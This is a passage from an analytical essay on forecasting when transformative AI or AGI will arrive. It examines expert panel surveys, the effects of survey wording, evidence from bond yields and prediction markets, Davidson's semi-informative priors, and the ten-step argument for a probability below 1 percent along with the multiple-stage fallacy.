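The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, whereas LEAP has a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who are surveyed every month. It also surveys members of the public for comparison.

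Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

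This test is demanding because a system fails it by falling short in a single occupation. But the test excludes physical work, and a system can pass it while costing more than a person, so HLMI is harder to reach in those respects.

The panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and then estimated when this would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80 percent for both experts and superforecasters. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same assumption, the experts' forecast gave a 25 percent chance of this happening before 2039 and a 75 percent chance before 2065.

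It is easy to quote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but that leaves out the other 20 percent. Multiplying the two answers gives the unconditional forecast:

- By 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20 percent
- By 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent
- By 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 percent

The experts' unconditional median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if we draw a straight line between the two points.

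The 20 percent is only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95, 80 and 30 percent, and the chance that it comes by 2039, if it comes before 2100, at 25, 10 and 50 percent. The medians are 80 and 25 percent, which multiply to 20. But the panelists' own forecasts for 2039 are about 24, 8 and 15 percent, with a median of 15. If the last two panelists swap their second answers, the forecasts become 24, 40 and 3 percent, and the median is 24. The simple product is about right if the people who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, which seems likely, but the published medians don't show whether they do.

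In the same survey, the panel answered a question closer to transformative AI, which used the writer Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale" for the impact of technologies. Electricity is at Level 8 on this scale, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24 percent chance of reaching Level 9 by 2040 and an 11 percent chance of reaching Level 10. The combined chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture is therefore 35 percent, compared with roughly 20 percent for AGI by 2039. The two figures can be consistent, because the first is an average and the second comes from medians, and because AI might transform the world while still failing LEAP's test in some occupation. But a reader looking for the experts' probability of transformative AI within about 14 years could use either figure.

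A looser definition of AGI can produce very different answers. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) ("Researchers warn of AI's greatest risk"), 22.3 percent of them thought such AI already existed, and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years. The sample is small and the respondents are not the same as LEAP's, so the definition may not account for the whole difference.

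### When a share of votes became a probability

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, rather than giving the probability of each scenario. On average, the experts predicted that 23 percent would choose rapid progress.

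*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which the institute published in November 2025, presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, an analyst who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Two panelists can expect the same share of votes for the "rapid" scenario while assigning very different probabilities to obvious rapid progress, and their answers would not reveal the difference. Suppose one thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress so obvious that everyone will choose that scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. Her expected vote share is 23 percent. Another gives such obvious progress only a 4 percent chance, but thinks that if the outcome is less clear, about 20 percent of the panel would still choose "rapid" because people read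 the descriptions differently. Her expected vote share is 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 20, or about 23 percent.

The question was worded unusually because no official statistic will record which of the three scenarios 2030 most resembled. To reward accurate answers, the institute needed the panel itself to judge the outcome. Reciprocal scoring is based on similar reasoning. The scenarios were also criticized because even "slow progress" included AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Forecasters who expected less had no lower option, though they could still choose "slow" as the best match. Putting an ambitious scenario at the bottom of the scale may also have made the others seem more ordinary than they were.

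The institute accepted the objection about probabilities. A note added to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, credits a critic who writes as titotal and quotes the new wording, in which the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say that events most closely resemble the rapid scenario. In December 2025, the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) was still using the earlier version, in which the average expert saw "only a 23% chance".

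### One in how many?

The largest known effect of wording comes from the public survey that accompanied the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up survey, it first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

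The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which of them affected the answers. Reading about lightning gives people a reason to think in odds of one in hundreds of thousands, while an empty percentage box gives them a reason to think in whole numbers from 0 to 100. Neither answer seems to reflect a belief that people had settled on before the survey.

Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers who say 5 percent also mean something tiny. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million, but who feels she must enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and they can hardly all have meant a tiny fraction of a percent. And researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI, and had probably come across other rare risks, gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of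 the rest. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect and expected it to be weaker among experts, who mostly had views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to handling probabilities.

These arguments are good for answers of 5 percent and above, but they help less with answers close to zero. Grace says many of the zeros and ones in her surveys might be better expressed as small fractions of a percent. The median answer of 0 percent for full automation within ten years could mean one chance in 300 or one in a billion. The experiment also concerned extinction, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts of when AI will arrive. Still, it suggests that forecasters who claim "below 1 percent" should explain how they chose between 1 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.001 percent, since a blank answer box won't have helped them choose.

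### What market prices can reveal

A survey respondent loses nothing by giving a careless answer, while an investor with wrong beliefs about the future can lose money. Some economists have therefore looked for forecasts of transformative AI in market prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2024), use the interest rate after inflation on long-term bonds. In a standard model, this real rate is roughly

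r = ρ + γg + δ

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth in consumption they expect, γ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a jump later, and δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less need to save. If they expect it to kill them, they have no reason to save at all. In both cases borrowers must offer more to attract savings, so real rates should rise. The authors show that real rates have in fact tended to be higher where people expected faster growth, and conclude that long-term rates are a promising way to track when investors expect transformative AI.

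The method is attractive because it doesn't require investors to agree on whether AI will be good or bad, but it is poor at detecting small probabilities. Consider a bond that makes one inflation-proof payment in 20 years. The payment is worth nothing to its owner in a future where she is dead, almost nothing in a future of enormous wealth, and the same as before in every other future. If the probability of transformative AI within those 20 years is p, the bond can therefore lose at most a share p of its price, and its yearly yield can rise by at most −ln(1 − p)/20. That is about 0.05 percentage points for a probability of 1 percent, 0.5 points for 10 percent and 3.5 points for 50 percent.

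Low long-term real interest rates would be evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is likely within 20 years. But they couldn't show whether investors put the chance at 1 percent or 10 percent, because real yields often move by half a percentage point within a year for reasons unrelated to AI.

Studying sudden changes in rates avoids part of this difficulty. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the model above, this means that investors lowered either their forecasts of growth or the probability they gave to extinction or extraordinary abundance.

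That is the opposite of what one would expect if each release had made investors think transformative AI was closer, but there are other explanations. Prices respond to the difference between news and expectations, so yields can fall after an impressive release if investors had expected a better one. The model also represents the whole population as one average person. If most of the gains go to the owners of AI companies while workers fear for their wages, the workers may save more, which would lower yields even if everyone expected rapid progress. There were also few major releases in the two years, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks.

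Prediction markets have more direct questions about AI, and Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that the markets' central estimates for AGI were in the 2030s. But prices may understate the probability that traders assign to a distant and transformative event. A person who bets that transformative AI will arrive by 2036 ties up her money for years. She is paid only if it arrives, when extra money may matter least to her, whereas someone who bets against it is paid in a world where money still works as it does now. So even if both think the probability is 10 percent, the first has reason to pay less than 10 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if she is right.

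## How low a probability does the historical record support?

Surveys and market prices reflect what people believe now. A forecaster can also look at how similar hopes turned out in the past. Sceptics point out that most technologies billed as revolutionary were not, and that people have confidently predicted human-level AI since the 1950s and been wrong each time a predicted date arrived. They conclude that any new prediction should start from a very low probability.

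The claim about revolutionary technologies is probably true, but it rests more on impression than on measurement. A fair count would need a list made before anyone knew how the technologies would turn out. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, suggested collecting ambitious predictions from about 1850 to 1920 and checking what share came true, but left that for future research. The failed predictions about AI are better documented.

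### Simon, Minsky and 95 dated predictions

AI research began with an optimistic forecast. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, proposed that ten scientists could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, chose the conference as one of their five case studies. Two leaders of the field, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, soon made bolder claims:

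- In 1958, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell wrote in the journal *Operations Research* that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do.
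- In *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), Minsky wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved.
- In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. The other forecasts failed more completely. These failures are good evidence that confident, early dates from eminent researchers deserve little trust, but much weaker evidence against a small probability. Someone who had given Simon's 1965 forecast a 5 percent chance would have looked sensible when its deadline passed in 1985.

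Famous mistakes are also a biased sample, since people remember them for being mistakes. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a broader collection of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had found them through a systematic literature search. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year given a 50 percent probability if there was one, and the median expert's answer if the source was a group.

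Predictions 50 years apart were common, even among experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). The time spans of the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

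They concluded that nothing in the data suggested experts were better than anyone else at dating AI. That seems right, but the resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it sounds. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so they had no successful predictions to compare. If people always predict AI in about 20 years, the predictions made about 20 years before it arrives will be right, even though they look just like the failed ones. The comparison also relies on the shapes of a few charts, one of which covers only 15 predictions.

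The sample probably leans towards early dates too, because people who think AI is very far off have less reason to publish a year. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but the database counts his whole survey as one prediction. Armstrong also reduced each forecast to one year, which discarded whatever probability the forecaster gave to much earlier dates, and that probability is what matters here.

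Armstrong and Sotala recommend being much less certain about any date for AI. Following this advice would lower the probability of AI within 20 years for someone who was sure it was 20 years away, and raise it for someone who was sure it was centuries away.

### What 70 years of failure are worth

If experts' dates contain little information, a sceptic can still point out that people have tried to build AGI since 1956 and haven't succeeded. Davidson calculated how much that fact should count. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that AGI did not yet exist.

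The simplest version of his method has four steps:

1. Treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI.
2. Choose f, the probability that the first year would succeed, judged before any research had begun.
3. Lower the probability after each failure. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(n + 1/f).
4. Multiply together the chances of failure in each of the next m years, and subtract the result from 1.

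Most of the terms in the multiplication cancel. With b = 1/f − 1, the chance of success within the next m years is

P = 1 − (n + b)/(n + m + b)

Suppose f is 1/300, so b is 299. By 2026, about 70 years had passed since 1956 without AGI, so the chance of AGI in the following year is 1/370. The chance that AGI does not arrive in any of the next 20 years is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 388/389, which reduces to 369/389. The probability of AGI within 20 years is therefore 20/389, or about 5 percent.

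The number b is also the median number of years that the forecaster would have expected in 1956 for AGI to take. Choosing f = 1/300 means thinking, before anyone had tried, that AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years.

The formula gives these results for other choices of f and for a starting date of 2000. Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around then, so a forecaster might think that earlier failures hardly count.

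| f | Median wait expected at the start | Chance in the first 20 years of research | Chance in the 20 years after 2026, counting from 1956 | The same, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 years | 29% | 14% | 21% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 17% | 11% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 6.3% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 1/3000 | 2,999 years | 0.66% | 0.65% | 0.66% |

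The absence of AGI so far lowers an optimist's estimate much more than a sceptic's. If f is 1/50, 70 years without AGI halve the 20-year probability. If f is 1/1000, they barely change it, because someone who expected to wait a thousand years learns almost nothing from the first 70.

In this model, the record of failure since 1956 is too short to bring the 20-year probability below 1 percent unless the forecaster was very pessimistic to begin with. For the probability to be that low in 2026, b must be more than 1,910, which means she expected in 1956 that AGI would probably take over 19 centuries. If she started with f = 1/300 instead, she would need about 1,700 years of failure to get below 1 percent. For a probability of at least 10 percent, she must have expected a wait of 110 years or less.

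A sceptic might argue that the count should start well before 1956, because people have been trying to automate their work since the earliest societies. When Davidson starts in 5000 BC and weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 3 percent with f at 1/300. Weighting every year equally lowers it to 0.2 percent, but a year of ancient farming was a much weaker test of whether people could build AGI than a year of modern research.

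### Choosing the reference class

Nearly everything therefore depends on f, and f depends on which past cases one thinks AGI resembles. Davidson used four reference classes:

| Reference class | What it implies for f | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
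| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The evidence for the mathematical conjectures is the best of the four classes, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. Davidson listed 11 achievements of science and engineering for the class he thought most relevant, and they took a median of 75 years. He picked them from fields that had succeeded, so in his cautious estimate he allowed for that bias by assuming only a 25 percent chance of success within 100 years.

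He settled on a range for f from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He called all the arguments for it fairly weak, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Changing f by a factor of three either way from 1/300 gives a 20-year probability in the worked example of between 2 and 11 percent.

A commenter on Davidson's introductory post, *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, observed that the same method should apply to other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or medicine that extends life faster than people age. This is a useful check. If 20 such technologies each had a 5 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, we should expect about one to arrive. Whether that sounds reasonable depends on how many technologies belong on the list. Davidson used the same kind of check to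 set his upper limits on f, but put little weight on the exact figures.

Another reader, responding to *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, called the method useless because there is no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could judge. The formula doesn't need a first trial, since one can choose the median wait instead of f. But nobody in 1956 had a good basis for choosing between a median wait of 100 years and one of 1,000.

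### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, because a handful of people worked on AI in the 1950s and tens of thousands do now. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with two other definitions of a trial: a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, and a 1 percent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

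The probability of AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020, came out as follows:

| Unit of effort | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The higher numbers come from growth in research and computing power. Davidson estimated that AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year, against 4.3 percent for American research as a whole, so each calendar year contained more trials than usual. Computing power was growing even faster. He assumed that its price would fall a hundredfold by 2036, and that the most expensive training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. The central figure of 15 percent also depends on giving half the weight to versions that count failures only from a recent date, which leaves out most of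 the earlier ones.

Davidson's overall estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. He chose the initial weights by intuition, giving 30 percent to each unit of effort and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI can never be built, and then adjusted them for the failure to build it so far.

He also calculated that the 8 percent would fall to 4.6 percent if there was still no AGI at the end of 2025. The lower figure applies now if we accept that nothing met his definition by then. Much of the fall comes from having fewer years left before 2036. In the calendar-year version with f at 1/300, the probability drops from 4.2 to 2.9 percent, but the probability for a full 16 years from the end of 2025 would still be almost 4.2 percent.

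### What the method leaves out

The formula makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI, which is absurd. Davidson tried versions in which researchers must first achieve several separate things. These make early success much less likely, but if the chance of AGI over the first hundred years is held fixed, the probability for 2036 rises slightly, from 4.2 percent to between 5.4 and 6.9 percent. The shape of the curve therefore affects the estimate much less than f does.

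A more serious limitation, and a deliberate one, is that the person in isolation never finds out what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving or what AI researchers expect. For the same spending and staff numbers, she would give the same probability whether a laboratory was one small step from AGI or every AI project had just collapsed. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term numbers too high, because the systems of the time were a long way from AGI. Someone impressed by the systems of late 2026 could object that it now makes those numbers too low.

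He left this evidence out because people disagree about it so much. He meant his number as a starting point. A person who begins at 5 percent can ask whether the remaining evidence should raise or lower her estimate, and by how much, instead of basing it all on a feeling about current systems. He expected people with strong views on that evidence to rely on his number less. Quoting his 8 percent as a complete forecast, or as proof that higher forecasts are unreasonable, therefore misuses it.

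### Steady trends are history too

Other writers see decades of regular growth in the historical record instead of a string of failures. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this view to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he extrapolated from the doubling of coal production to a general "Law of Acceleration", and he later predicted that technological progress would become practically infinite by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off but thinks a faster-growing one then takes over, so he expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over transformative AI are largely disputes about how history works, which technical knowledge can't settle.

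Adams's deadline has passed, so bold extrapolations have failed too. But a forecaster can use trends without believing in a law of history. Sarma and colleagues think that growth in computing power has predictive value because it follows from the economics of hardware, and that AI performance has improved in a fairly regular way as developers scaled up their models. Forecasters can measure such trends every year, whereas from the absence of AGI they learn only that it hasn't arrived yet. Davidson himself says that extrapolation is usually more useful than his method where people can measure progress towards a goal, as with the number of transistors on a chip.

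For AGI, nobody knows how much progress is needed. Armstrong and Sotala call Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, a wildly successful prediction. But they object to predicting human-level AI from faster computers alone, because more computing power is enough only if no new insight is needed. Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach top scores on leading tests within two years, and that test questions sometimes leak into training data. A steep rise in benchmark scores may show only that the test was too narrow.

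A sceptic who believes that AGI needs a new insight has a good reason to distrust these trends, but a much weaker reason to assign a probability below 1 percent. As Armstrong and Sotala point out, the timing of insights is far harder to predict than the timing of progress from steady work, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. If nobody can tell when the missing insight will come, it is hard to be 99 percent sure that it won't come in the next 20 years.

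## What should disputed premises do to the probability?

Davidson's person in isolation knows how long people have been trying to build AGI, but not what they still have to do. Another way to estimate the probability is to list everything that must happen first, judge how likely each item is, and multiply those probabilities. Each item is a premise that someone can dispute.

The clearest argument for a probability below 1 percent, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), takes this form. It was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability between about 10 and 45 percent. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting tournaments. Both expected AGI eventually, and their argument was only about the date.

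### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably be trained to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must be in wide use by 2043, at no more than $25 an hour. They divided the event into ten steps and judged each one on the assumption that the steps above it had succeeded:

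| Step | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Nobody knows how yet, but progress is promising |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% | Many skills take people years of practice, one attempt after another |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | Computers are far less efficient than brains |
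| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Basic physical tasks remain unsolved after decades |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | The necessary investment may be enormous |
| Regulation doesn't cause a critical delay | 70% | Governments will probably act if jobs are at risk |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | An early AGI may advise people to slow down |
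| War doesn't cause a delay | 70% | China may invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made |
| Pandemics don't cause a delay | 90% | Better biotechnology makes engineered diseases easier |
| An economic depression doesn't cause a delay | 95% | Severe depressions are rare |

The probabilities of the steps multiply to 0.4 percent. Removing every risk of regulation, war and other interruptions would raise the result only to 1.1 percent. The three steps that lower it most are learning speed, running costs, and the production of chips and power. If those three were certain, the result would be 14 percent.

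The lowest number, 16 percent for running costs, depends heavily on how much computation a human brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ basic operations a second. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought she had underestimated the complexity of a neuron by a factor of about 1,000, and how often it computes by a factor of about 100. They calculated that a computer doing 10²⁰ operations a second would cost about $250,000 an hour at 2023 prices. By the same arithmetic, one doing 10¹⁵ would cost $2.50 an hour, so if AGI needs only as much computation as Cotra's lower figure, it was already affordable in 2023. They allowed for a large error, giving an 80 percent chance that AGI would need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more computation than the brain.

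Several steps look different after 2025 and 2026. Commercial AI systems now do skilled work in programming and mathematics with far fewer than the 100,000 chips per worker that the brain comparison implied. This makes low running costs more plausible, though the abilities these systems still lack may need much more computation. Investment has also grown greatly. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent about $448 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Not all of that went on AI, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had doubted that anyone would invest on the necessary scale while returns were uncertain.

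Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggested that AI might get round slow human-style practice through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on many problems in parallel. AI companies now train models this way. It works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so it is weaker evidence about jobs like summer camp counsellor, one of their examples. They also saw the slow progress of driverless cars as a sign that something was missing from AI algorithms, though they said commercial success this decade would not surprise them. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Cheap robots that can do most physical work still don't exist.

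Suppose we raise the probability for learning speed from 40 to 70 percent, for running costs from 16 to 50 percent, and for production from 46 to 70 percent. The total then becomes 3.3 percent. These revisions are only illustrative, but a forecaster who accepted them could no longer claim "below 1 percent", even if they still had doubts about every technical step.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4 percent and Karnofsky's 10 percent could both be correct, because they are probabilities of different events. Karnofsky would count AI that transformed the world through scientific research alone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require robots as well, and they explicitly exclude human-level AI that writes well-cited scientific papers but costs too much to run widely.

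### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying ten numbers below 1 nearly always gives a small result, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit:

| Probability of each of ten steps | Total |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

The paper's total is what ten steps at 58 percent each would give. Ten steps at 63 percent would give 1 percent, and ten at 79 percent would give 10 percent. Differences of about 16 percentage points on each of ten judgments, many of them intuitive, could therefore explain the whole dispute between a probability of at most 1 percent and one of at least 10 percent.

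Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns against this style of reasoning in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is a 2015 article by Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall, and Trump won. One surprise can't prove that 2 percent was wrong, but the reasoning has three common faults:

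- People judge each stage by what they believe today. They should ask what they would believe after watching every earlier stage succeed. Someone who had seen Trump win five times would have had good reason to think him a strong candidate, and so to give him more than 50 percent at the sixth. Even people who know this find it hard to adjust far enough.
- They leave out other routes to the same result, or treat optional stages as necessary.
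- They avoid probabilities close to 1 because these sound overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that prediction markets gave Trump about 75 percent in late March 2016. That implied something like an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then surviving the party convention. A person who refuses to give numbers that high can make anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

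Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake and deny repeating it. They say they imagined a world already on its way to transformative AGI, where they expected much faster construction of chip factories and power stations than today, but also more regulation and a higher risk of war. They worded the steps broadly so that many technical routes would satisfy each one. The same method gives a 41 percent probability of transformative AGI by 2100, since by then even AGI that learns as slowly as people could have finished its training, and the world could have recovered from a war or a depression.

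The 41 percent shows that their method can produce a large number, but not that they adjusted the 2043 numbers far enough. For instance, they gave fast learning a 40 percent chance, assuming that people had already invented the algorithms for AGI. Developers have trained today's leading systems in months, so if someone finds those algorithms before 2043, there is a good chance that the algorithms will also allow fast training. On that view, 40 percent is too low even for someone who accepts 60 percent for the algorithms.

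Readers can't tell from the percentages alone whether a forecaster imagined the earlier steps had happened when estimating each later one. Yudkowsky made the same criticism of Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. In a reply added to *The multiple stage fallacy*, Kaufman said he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps but had not explained this clearly.

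Estimating the probability of the whole event directly as well is a useful check. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected something below 10 percent and were surprised when their ten numbers gave 0.4 percent. They concluded that intuition underestimates how much a series of requirements lowers the probability, but the surprise could equally have meant that some of the ten numbers were too low.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that optimists can make the opposite mistake. Giving each of ten independent routes to AGI a 20 percent chance of working implies an 89 percent chance that at least one will work. At 5 percent each, that chance is 40 percent, and at 1 percent each it is 10 percent. The result will be too high if the forecaster avoids very small numbers or counts variations on one idea as separate routes.

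### When the argument itself may be wrong

However carefully a forecaster chooses the numbers, her argument may contain a flaw that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. They were writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might destroy the Earth. If a safety report calculates the chance of catastrophe as one in a billion, they argue, that is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

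P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the event, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

The same rule applies to AI. Suppose an argument gives transformative AI a 0.1 percent chance by some date. A reader thinks the argument is 90 percent likely to be sound, and would put the chance at 10 percent if it is not:

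0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.1%

Nearly all of the 1.1 percent comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Using the ten-step figure of 0.4 percent instead of 0.1 raises the total to 1.4 percent. To get a total below 1 percent, this reader would have to be about 94 percent sure that the ten-step argument is sound.

Ord and colleagues suggest judging how sure to be of an argument by looking separately at its theory, model and calculations. The theory behind the ten steps is a theorem about conditional probabilities, and anyone can check the multiplication. The doubt is about the model: whether every step is necessary, how good a guide the brain is to computing needs, and whether AI could speed up several steps at once. Ord and colleagues cite a study of articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results. Most were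 minor slips in rounding or copying, but the articles came from established sciences with data to analyse. It is hard to see why anyone should be 94 percent sure of ten judgments about technologies that don't exist yet.

A sceptic can reply that 10 percent is far too high a probability to use if the argument for 0.1 percent fails. The formula doesn't supply that number, and refuting an argument for 0.1 percent is not evidence for 10 percent. If the reader instead uses the 5 percent that Davidson's method gives with f at 1/300, the total in the first example is only 0.6 percent. A forecaster can therefore stay below 1 percent without being certain of any one argument, but she needs a second reason for a low number that still holds if the first fails. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for this purpose because they are less likely to fail together.

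The rule also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument gives transformative AI a 99 percent chance by 2036, and the reader again thinks the argument is 90 percent likely to be sound and otherwise falls back on 10 percent. The total is then about 90 percent, and the probability that transformative AI does not arrive by 2036 rises roughly tenfold, from 1 to 10 percent. The correction matters much less for estimates in the middle, so an estimate of 15 percent would become 14.5 percent.

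Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a claim that seems to conflict with this, which is that good new information should usually move a forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent. If someone whose forecast is 20 percent consults a perfect oracle, there is an 80 percent chance that her forecast will drop to zero. They suggest that their essay should have a similar but weaker effect. That is right if the essay's information is reliable, and the formula gives how much of that movement should remain once a reader allows for the chance that it isn't.

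### Three premises in dispute

Sarma and colleagues conclude that clearer definitions would remove only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often still disagree widely. The researchers group the remaining disputes under three cruxes, questions whose answers would move the two sides towards or away from each other. These are whether present methods are enough, how quickly AI could improve, and how quickly the economy would change.

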